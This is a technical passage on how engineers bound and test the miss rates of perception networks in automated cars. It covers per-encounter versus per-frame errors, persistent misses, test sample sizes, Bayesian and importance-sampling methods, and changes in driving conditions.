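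| Scene | Frames tested | Measured frame miss rate | Frame miss rate with margin | Resulting bound per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives a bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or about one missed encounter in 10,000. Nearly 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars there. The crowded bound is high because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, and the formula magnifies such margins. For uncrowded scenes, for example, raising p from the measured 5.2% to 6.7% multiplies the result by about 19.

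The result also depends on which viewing conditions engineers choose, and they may choose badly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car example but uses a program to find the conditions. The program groups scenes by features such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast, and engineers can then calculate the share of errors in each group.

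To finish the calculation, Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. It travels 1.11 metres between frames, so about 0.22% of frames end such an encounter. They also assume, to be cautious, that every series of 14 or more misses ends in a crash. Multiplying 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ by 0.0022 gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

This number is in crashes per frame, so it can't be compared directly with the illustrative car's tolerable rate, even though the two look close. At ten frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash in 126 hours. As a check, multiplying 80 encounters per hour by 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ also gives about 0.008. The true rate could be much lower because several of the assumptions are cautious, but it could also be higher because the calculation assumes that frames are independent.

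### Misses that persist

Salay and colleagues concede that misses in different frames are not independent for unusual cars. If the detector misses such a car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. They distinguish between causes of misses that change from frame to frame, such as rain, and causes that stay the same, such as a car body that reflects the laser poorly.

Suppose there are 1% of stopped cars that the detector misses in every frame. The miss rate per encounter is then at least 1%, about 100 times the stated bound. At 80 encounters per hour, the car would hit a stopped car about every 75 minutes if nothing else intervened. The frame test would not reveal this, because if the detector misses each of the other cars in 4.2% of frames, the overall frame miss rate is still the measured 5.2%.

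In general, if q is the share of objects that the network misses throughout, then

miss rate per encounter = q + (1 − q) · P

where P is the probability of a dangerous series of misses for all other objects. A better tracker or a higher frame rate can reduce P but not q. For the illustrative car, q alone must stay below one in a million.

The same car shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. It can stop in time if it has enough information after 15 frames. If the planner needs only one detection and the frames are independent, the segmenter misses an encounter only by failing 15 times in a row. A frame miss rate of almost 40% would then meet the limit of 10⁻⁶, because 0.398¹⁵ is about 10⁻⁶. If the planner waits for three consecutive detections, the permitted frame miss rate falls to about 3.4%. But if the segmenter fails in all 15 frames for one pedestrian in 10,000, its encounter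 miss rate is at least 100 times the limit under either rule, while those failures add only 0.01 percentage points to its frame miss rate.

Misses are likely to persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one KITTI recording, a detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. If a tracker assumes that misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, these three misses lower its estimated probability that the car is still there from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for persistence, the estimate falls only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent errors notably improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested on KITTI.

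Long gaps in detection are also more dangerous than scattered misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how a car following another vehicle reacts to artificial perception errors. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle more often, but only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect.

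A permitted miss rate for single images can overlook dependence between misses, as an aviation example shows. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* considers a network that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Assuming that misses are independent across images, the paper derives a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image.

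The paper acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that the target is still valid because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images is a counterexample. It meets the target of 0.1 per image but misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. The paper also requires engineers to test the system against the limit per taxi operation, using realistic image sequences, and only that test would expose such a network.

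For a segmenter, the equivalent is to count missed encounters directly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar object detection, counts each recorded sequence as one piece of evidence unless engineers can show that its frames are independent. This considerably reduces the amount of evidence, since 30 frames of one pedestrian count as one result.

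### Inputs from traffic, planner and tracker

A direct count of missed encounters still measures more than the network. The stopped-car example shows how many other parts contribute to the result.

| Input | Value in the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame miss rate, with margin | 6.7% or 11.0% | The network and the test scenes |
| Missed frames before the track is lost | 9 | The tracker |
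| Frames without braking that make a crash unavoidable | 5 | Speed, brakes and planner |
| Frames per encounter | Up to 55 | Speed, braking and frame rate |
| Share of crowded scenes | Up to 4.3% | Traffic |
| Distance between encounters | 500 m | Roads and traffic |
| Crashes per dangerous series of misses | 1 | A cautious assumption |

Only the frame miss rate describes the network, although it also varies with the scenes. Salay and colleagues note that when developers retrain the network, they therefore need to recalculate only the bounds that depend on this rate, and they can reuse the test data.

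Conversely, a change elsewhere in the system can invalidate the permitted miss rate of an unchanged network. If the tracker dropped a car after four missed frames instead of nine, nine misses in an encounter could be enough for a crash. For uncrowded scenes, the bound per encounter would rise about 900-fold, from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1%. Keeping missed objects in the tracker longer lowers the bound but also keeps false objects longer, which can cause needless braking. It helps only after the network has detected an object, so it doesn't help when a pedestrian the network has never detected steps out from behind a van.

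The traffic inputs also vary, because they depend partly on the automated car itself. In an example from Putze and colleagues, a system that works only in traffic jams spends more of its time behind trucks than an ordinary driver does, so figures from human driving may be wrong for it.

The planner may contribute more accidents than the network. When Popov and colleagues assumed perfect perception but gave the driving software a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 1.2%. That is 12 times the probability for a car that overlooks one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise drives perfectly. The comparison depends on the chosen values, but it shows why a manufacturer shouldn't allocate the whole tolerable accident rate to the network.

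Different companies can act when a network fails to meet its target, because the inputs come from different parts of the car. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* assigns some measures to the detector's supplier, who can choose another detection threshold, and others to the vehicle manufacturer, who can restrict the ODD or add safeguards in tracking, sensor fusion or planning. A supplier who promises a miss rate per encounter would have to specify the tracker, planner, speeds and traffic for which the promise holds.

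## How much testing a miss rate requires

The illustrative car's segmenter may miss at most one encounter in a million. To check this, engineers have to record encounters, pay people to label them, run the network and count the misses. They can calculate how many encounters they need if the encounters are independent and resemble those customers will have.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the true miss rate per encounter. The chance that the network handles one encounter correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent encounters correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want this chance to be at most 5% for a network at the limit, so that it rarely passes by luck. Solving for n gives

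n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 10⁻⁶, the test needs 3.0 million encounters without a miss. At one encounter per hour, 100 test cars driving eight hours a day would take more than ten years to collect them.

A network can fail this test even if its miss rate is below the permitted limit. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million encounters without a miss. Engineers can improve its chances of passing by using a longer test that allows a few misses.

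| Misses allowed | Encounters required | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 19.4 million | 82% | over 99% |

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses sample sizes that give a good enough system at least an 80% chance of passing. By that standard, a segmenter with half the permitted miss rate needs the test in the last row. The paper calls its sample sizes practically manageable, but its example permits one miss in 1,000.

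Engineers have to choose a row before the test starts. If they plan for no misses but extend the test to 4.7 million encounters after seeing one, using the rule for one miss, a network whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The term "95% confidence" comes from the same 5%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines it for a test without failures as meaning that, if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failure would be at most 5%. This does not mean that a network that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit. Suppose 100 networks are tested, of which 90 are just over the limit and ten miss only one encounter in 100 million. About 4.5 of the 90 and 9.7 of the ten would pass, so nearly a third of the networks that pass would be over the limit.

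The manufacturer also has to estimate how many encounters the car has per hour. If it allots half of its 5% risk of error to that estimate, the test for misses must reach 97.5% confidence, which takes 3.7 million encounters.

### Why frames do not count as encounters

Three million frames are much easier to collect, because at 10 frames per second they amount to 83 hours of video. But the illustrative car has only about 83 encounters in that time, and 83 encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 3.5%.

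Medical and educational researchers have a similar problem when they study patients of the same practice or students in the same class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of observations n by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, every observation counts in full. If ρ is 1, all results in a group are the same, so, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, measuring more than one member of the group brings no advantage.

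Suppose a test has a million frames in 5,000 sequences of 200 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 100.5, or about 10,000. If the network misses nobody, the test supports a frame miss rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴, whereas a million independent frames would support 3 × 10⁻⁶. The corrected figure is still a rate per frame, and engineers can't convert it into a rate per encounter without knowing how long misses last.

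A test without misses also gives no information about ρ, because there are no misses to show clustering. Engineers would have to take ρ from another network or guess it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) avoids the problem by using only frames recorded some distance apart. It assumes that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. The paper calls this spacing an ad hoc assumption, and it is doubtful for pedestrians, since someone first visible at 50 metres still appears in about five frames taken 10 metres apart. Counting each encounter as one result is safer.

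Encounters from the same shift can also depend on each other because they share weather, streets and a camera lens. If each shift contains eight encounters whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the 3.0 million encounters are equivalent to only about 1.8 million independent ones.

### The limits of testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the software fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

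However, they allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If the software receives one input per hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years.

A segmenter with one encounter per hour looks like such a system. Replaying 3.0 million recorded encounters of three seconds each would take one computer 104 days, or less time with more computers. The limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour is also less strict than the rates below 10⁻⁷ that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. But they add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which for a segmenter means labelling, and that this often takes longer than running the program.

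Gottschalk and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal estimated the cost of labelling enough images to show that a perception system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. In their best case, the test needs 1.5 trillion frames and costs 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The estimate relies on several rough assumptions, and they note that counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. They include frames that look harmless because some fatal accidents with driver assistance began in situations that people would not have considered critical.

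The illustrative test is much smaller because it contains only encounters. Labelling the 90 million frames in its 3.0 million encounters would cost between about 70 million and 2 billion euros, based on the range of labelling times and wages in the Wuppertal study. A large manufacturer could afford the lower figure. But someone must first find the encounters in three million hours of driving, and this search may miss the same people the network misses.

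The second paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), shows that an observer who has no earlier knowledge of a system's failure rate and has seen it run for t hours without failure should expect a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without one. After 3.0 million encounters without a miss, there is therefore a 50% chance that the segmenter will miss someone in the next 3.0 million. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, has that many encounters in 30 days. This is compatible with the car's limit, which allows that fleet one miss every ten days on average, but it shows that a failure-free test gives little assurance about periods longer than the test itself.

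If a less favourable calculation of the permitted miss rate applies and the limit is 10⁻⁹, the test needs 3 billion encounters. The 1993 conclusion then applies to segmenters too.

### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about the network before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior. But with so few misses to observe, the prior strongly influences the result, and nobody can justify a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible miss rate.

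Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief. Zhao and colleagues start from an engineering goal ε, a rate well below the limit p, and the assessor's confidence θ that the system meets this goal. Of all the priors that fit this belief, they use the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. For a test without failures, this prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The confidence that the system meets the limit is then

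confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the paper's example, the classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

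For the illustrative car, let the goal be a miss rate of 10⁻⁸, also 100 times better than the limit.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much of the final confidence can come from the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test, and one who starts out 90% confident needs the test to add only five percentage points.

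Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A segmenter on its own has no such subsystem. Earlier networks built by the same process would provide little support, as Littlewood and Strigini show. If n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the developers would need eight earlier segmenters that all met the goal of 10⁻⁸, and demonstrating that for one segmenter would take 300 million encounters.

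A failure during the test also greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per mile and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate a requirement of 3.9 billion miles, because the accident is strong evidence against the car under the least favourable prior.

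All these figures assume independent results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts this. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but assigns some probability to successes and failures coming in runs. As the software passes more tests, confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses rises at first. It then falls, because a very long run without failures may have another explanation, such as easy test cases or a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

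A segmenter may show no misses in a test because it rarely misses people, or because the labels omit the same people it misses. In the second case, the test would show no misses however long it ran. Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures followed by many successes can eventually justify more confidence than no failures, because the failures are evidence against a test that always gives the same result. A manufacturer could partly check whether its test can detect misses by inserting known ones and seeing whether its reviewers find them.

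### Oversampling difficult encounters

Random driving produces mostly easy encounters, so engineers may prefer to collect more difficult ones and correct the result afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the car meets encounter x on the road with probability P(x), and the test includes it with probability Q(x), the estimated miss rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ m(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

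where n is the number of test encounters and m(xᵢ) is 1 if the network misses encounter i and 0 if not. The fraction P/Q is a weight that reduces the influence of encounters that the test contains too often.

Suppose 1% of encounters on the road are difficult, for instance because the pedestrian is in the dark and half hidden. The network misses one in 20,000 of these and one in 100 million of the others, so its overall miss rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A random test of 3.0 million encounters contains 30,000 difficult ones, and the network misses one or two of them on average. If half of the test encounters are difficult, it misses about 75. Each of these counts as 0.02 misses because difficult encounters are 50 times as common in the test as on the road. The typical error of the estimated miss rate falls from about 80% to about 20%.

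The gain disappears if the test contains no misses and engineers want a guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate. They must then allow for the possibility that all the network's misses occur in ordinary encounters. Since these make up 99% of traffic, establishing the limit takes nearly 3 million ordinary encounters, however many difficult ones the test also contains.

To test fewer encounters, engineers must assume something about the ordinary ones, for example that the network misses them at most a hundredth as often as the difficult ones. Under that assumption, about 60,000 difficult encounters without a miss are enough, a fiftieth of the number otherwise needed. But this reduction depends entirely on the assumption, and people are poor judges of which encounters a network will miss. If an unusual coat pattern in daylight causes the misses, a test on dark streets will not reveal them.

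Looking inside the network can help engineers choose what to test. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) used 383 street images to examine a pedestrian detector. They found ten internal feature maps that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. These maps were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians, but for at most 25% when the researchers masked the lower half. The ordinary test score would not have revealed this dependence. It is a reason to include more people whose legs are hidden in the test, although it does not prove that the detector misses them.

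The weights are another source of error. If difficult encounters make up 2% of traffic instead of the assumed 1%, the true miss rate in the example is about twice the estimate. The problem grows when engineers describe encounters by many properties, such as light, rain, clothing and road layout, because they need to know how often each combination occurs. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that uses importance sampling to shorten a road test. They also warn that a route may correlate with failures without causing them, and that a sampling plan developed for one system may not suit another.

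### Simulated encounters

A simulator can produce millions of encounters without endangering anyone, and it supplies perfect labels because the program itself placed the pedestrian in the scene. One method that Betschinske and colleagues describe combines it with traffic data in four steps:

1. Engineers list the types of scenario in the ODD.
2. They estimate how often each type occurs per hour of driving.
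3. They simulate how the system responds to each type.
4. They multiply each failure rate by the frequency of its scenario and add up the results.

This works like reweighting, except that the failure rates come from artificial images, and the network may not treat real images the same way. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road tests completely, and note that small errors in a model can greatly affect the outcome.

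For a segmenter with a miss rate limit of 10⁻⁶, a very small gap between simulation and reality can hide a failure to meet the limit. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a reflective material that the simulator draws incorrectly, and the network misses all of them on real roads. The true miss rate is at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit, but the simulated rate can be zero after a billion encounters. To rule out such a gap by testing, engineers would need the millions of real encounters that simulation was meant to avoid.

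Simulated scenes also cover only selected values of each property. Engineers may test the network on a pedestrian at 20 and 25 metres and assume that it behaves similarly at 22. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this assumption does not hold in general, and a literature survey that found no method for ensuring that it holds.

A test track provides real camera images and lets engineers repeat rare situations, such as a dummy moving out from behind a van. But the surroundings are much simpler than a city street, so the network is tested against few of the backgrounds that might confuse it. Simulations and test tracks are therefore good for finding misses, which reveal weaknesses that engineers can investigate, but even a million successes there provide little evidence about the miss rate on the road.

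### Reusing the test and retraining the network

The zero-failure bound holds for one network and one test that played no part in its development. In practice, engineers test a version, improve it and test again. If they test 20 versions whose miss rates are all just over the limit, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes a test set at 95% confidence.

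They can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the versions. With 20 attempts, each version has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 6.0 million encounters instead of 3.0 million. The correction works only if developers learn nothing from each attempt except whether the version passed.

Developers who can see which people the network missed will be tempted to train on those images. Suppose a network misses six of 3.0 million encounters, and the developers add those six to the training data. The new version may detect all six and pass the same test without a miss. Its miss rate on the road could still be about two in a million, because it may still miss other pedestrians with the same features who were not in the test. To avoid this, a manufacturer can use one set of encounters to find weaknesses and a separate set, which developers cannot see, for the final measurement.

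Retraining may also invalidate evidence about the old network. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the software. Developers can't rely on a trend of improvement either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program's failure rates after each of its first six repairs and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach their target. Finding the last of those faults by testing would take about 340,000 years.

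Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence carries over if the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to meet the limit with 90% prior confidence. The last column applies the same formula to the illustrative segmenter, whose old version has passed 750,000 encounters.

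| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality | Further encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 210,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the calculation assumes no prior confidence in the new version and uses only the comparison with the old one. Even a small doubt about a retrained network therefore adds a lot of testing.

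*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

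The recordings and their labels remain more useful than the old result. If the camera is unchanged, engineers can replay the closed set through the new network, applying the correction for repeated attempts. They can also run both versions on new, unlabelled recordings and have people check only the encounters where the outputs differ enough to affect braking. The new miss rate can't exceed the old one by more than the share of encounters that only the new version misses, and all of those encounters are among the ones people check. This avoids most of the labelling, but the manufacturer still needs about three million new encounters to show that this share is below one in a million.

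## When the measured miss rate stops applying

Three million test encounters without a miss support an upper limit on the miss rate only for the mix of encounters in the recordings. If customers drive more at night, or among objects that never appeared in the recordings, the segmenter's miss rate can be higher even if its weights haven't changed.

### One average over many conditions

Suppose engineers sort encounters into conditions, such as day and night, so that each encounter belongs to exactly one. The overall miss rate per encounter is then

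p = Σ w_c · p_c

where w_c is the share of encounters in condition c and p_c is the miss rate there.

The example car's segmenter is allowed to miss one encounter in a million. Suppose it misses one in 5 million by day and one in 100,000 at night.

| Share of encounters at night | Overall miss rate | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Within it |
| 8.2% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | At it |
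| 20% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Twice as high |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Five times as high |

A network that passes when 5% of encounters happen at night fails when 9% do, and the change from summer to winter could cause that increase. Even at 5%, pedestrians at night face a miss rate ten times the limit. A miss at night may also be more likely to cause an injury. If the chance of injury from a miss is 55% at night and 5% by day, as assumed earlier, the car causes about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, nearly three times the tolerable rate, even though its overall miss rate is within the limit.

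A manufacturer can avoid this dependence on the mix by requiring the segmenter to meet the limit in every condition. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition and can't exceed the highest of them, so it then stays within the limit however the shares change. The encounters within each condition must still resemble the recorded ones, since a night test on lit main roads is weak evidence for performance on unlit lanes.

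This requirement greatly increases the amount of testing. If 5% of encounters happen at night, a random test of 3.0 million encounters contains about 150,000 night encounters. If the network misses none of them, the result supports a night miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the limit. Engineers would need 3.0 million night encounters, and another 3.0 million in each other condition. Salay and colleagues note that engineers who start from single frames may also need a different conversion to encounters for each condition, because the link between single errors and a dangerous series can change with the viewing conditions.

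### Misses in rain and fog

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured how much one network's performance varies with weather and light. The network was a detector that draws boxes around people, not a segmenter. They ran it on the validation images of BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes labeled by weather and time of day.

| Condition | People in the images | Missed | Miss rate per person |
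|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 8,549 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 157 | 42% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77% |

These rates count every labelled person in every image, however far away, so they are much higher than a miss rate per encounter would be. The overall rate matches the rate for clear days, so it does not reveal the problem in fog. But the fog rate is based on only 22 people. Even if their results were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 92%.

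Herd and colleagues therefore assign each condition an uncertainty of 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of observations. This gives 0.05% for clear days and 8% for foggy dawns and dusks. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The miss rate is 100%, but the uncertainty of 67% shows engineers that this figure is almost worthless. The network needs improvement if a condition has a poor result and low uncertainty, but if the uncertainty is high, more recordings are needed, or the condition has to be excluded from the ODD until someone collects them.

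The method requires correct weather labels. If engineers mislabeled 1% of the clear-day people as foggy dawn, the 22 observations would become about 64, and the apparent miss rate in fog would fall from 77% to 50%. Herd and colleagues simulated such errors and found that rare conditions are the most sensitive to them, because they have few correctly labeled observations to outweigh the mistakes.

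### Testing whether a target still holds

Once engineers have met a target under one condition, they can test whether they also meet it under another. Milin Patel and Rolf Jung of Kempten University of Applied Sciences developed such a test in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, published in October 2026. They worked with car detectors that use lidar, and their target limits false detections, not misses.

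Each detector was an ensemble of four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. It reported a car only if at least three of the four found it. The software then calculated an uncertainty for each detection, based either on how much the networks disagreed about the car's position and size or on their confidence that a car was there, with lower confidence meaning higher uncertainty. It rejected every detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The target limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong, calculated per frame and averaged over frames.

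The procedure has three steps:

1. In one condition, such as near distance, engineers raise the threshold in small steps and keep the last value for which the data still show, at 95% confidence, that the target is met.
2. They apply this threshold unchanged to separate data from another condition, such as far distance.
3. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there and compare it with the limit.

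| Outcome | Position of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | Evidence that the target holds in the new condition |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Evidence that it does not hold, so engineers must change the threshold, the ODD or the system |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Engineers record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

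If even the lowest threshold fails in the first step, there is nothing to transfer.

Patel and Jung ran the test on 3,769 frames from 45 KITTI drives and 6,019 frames from 150 scenes in nuScenes, another driving dataset. They examined changes between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, each with its own trained detector. Before computing any outcome, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They repeated the analysis on five random splits of the data.

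With every frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, one threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Thresholds also failed in some divisions after two of the changes in distance, but none failed after a change in weather. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved to far distances or rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one type of uncertainty, while those moved in the opposite direction always passed. Results from an easy test condition are therefore poor evidence that a threshold will hold in a harder one.

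However, frames from the same recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one result, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were a definite "applicable" or "not applicable". All five were "applicable", on nuScenes at the 10% limit. Neither dataset gave a definite outcome at any target limit. Under the zero-failure bound, a 1% limit requires at least 299 sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, in each condition. The nuScenes data had 150 sequences in total, 24 of them daytime scenes in rain.

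AUROC, a common quality score, would not have revealed the failures in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. For one type of uncertainty, AUROC rose from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. Yet the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. One reason is that wrong detections were more common in rain before the software rejected any, and AUROC does not depend on how common they are.

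The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one case almost none. Discarding nearly all detections keeps the number of false ones low, but it also keeps detections of real cars from reaching the planner. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

Their measured rates do not carry over to a segmenter, because rain affects laser pulses and camera images differently, and the nuScenes detector, which they trained for about half the usual time, found only 40% of the labelled cars. The three outcomes still apply if engineers replace the share of wrong detections with the miss rate per encounter. Suppose they test the illustrative segmenter on one million night encounters. Four or more misses would show that it exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁶ at night. No misses would be inconclusive, because the interval would still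 extend to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A network that misses one night encounter in 100,000 would produce about ten misses in this test, so engineers need far less data to reject such a network than to confirm that a network meets the limit.

### Conditions nobody listed

All of this assumes that engineers know which conditions to separate. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness within a model, such as whether the next pedestrian wears dark clothes. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap that engineers know about, such as a miss rate in fog based on 22 people. Ontological uncertainty means that the model omits something relevant without anyone knowing. More data of the same kind narrows a known gap, but an omission can go unnoticed until something surprising happens. Gansch and Adee argue that developers can never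 completely rule out such omissions on open roads, and that observing cars in operation is better suited to finding them than building tolerance into the design.

Engineers can find some of the conditions they overlooked in data they already have. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), experts first listed conditions they expected to affect a lidar detector, such as partly hidden or poorly reflecting objects. A program used recordings to model how often the detector missed objects under each combination of conditions. It then picked out scenes whose results were improbable under this model, and the experts looked for an explanation. In one scene, they suspected cars loaded on a trailer or labeling errors. If adding a suspected condition to the model reduces the number of improbable scenes, that supports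 the suspicion.

This search can only find conditions that occur in the recordings. To estimate how much is missing from them, statisticians use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing. If engineers sort n encounters into kinds, and f₁ kinds occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 10,000 recorded encounters include 120 kinds that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unrecorded kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula by imagining one encounter removed from the record. That encounter would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind occurs once in the full record, which is true of 120 of the 10,000.

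*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, or a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 encounters. The formula also assumes independent draws. If a test car passes the same street musician on five consecutive days, a rare kind of encounter appears five times and no longer counts toward f₁, so the estimate is too low.

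A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. If engineers distinguish only day and night, they will soon have seen both many times, and the estimate will be zero. If they finely distinguish light, weather, clothing, posture and background, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of kinds from 14 to 78, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With even finer categories, about 95% fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper reports the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, but with so few records and so many possible diagnoses, a high figure was almost inevitable.

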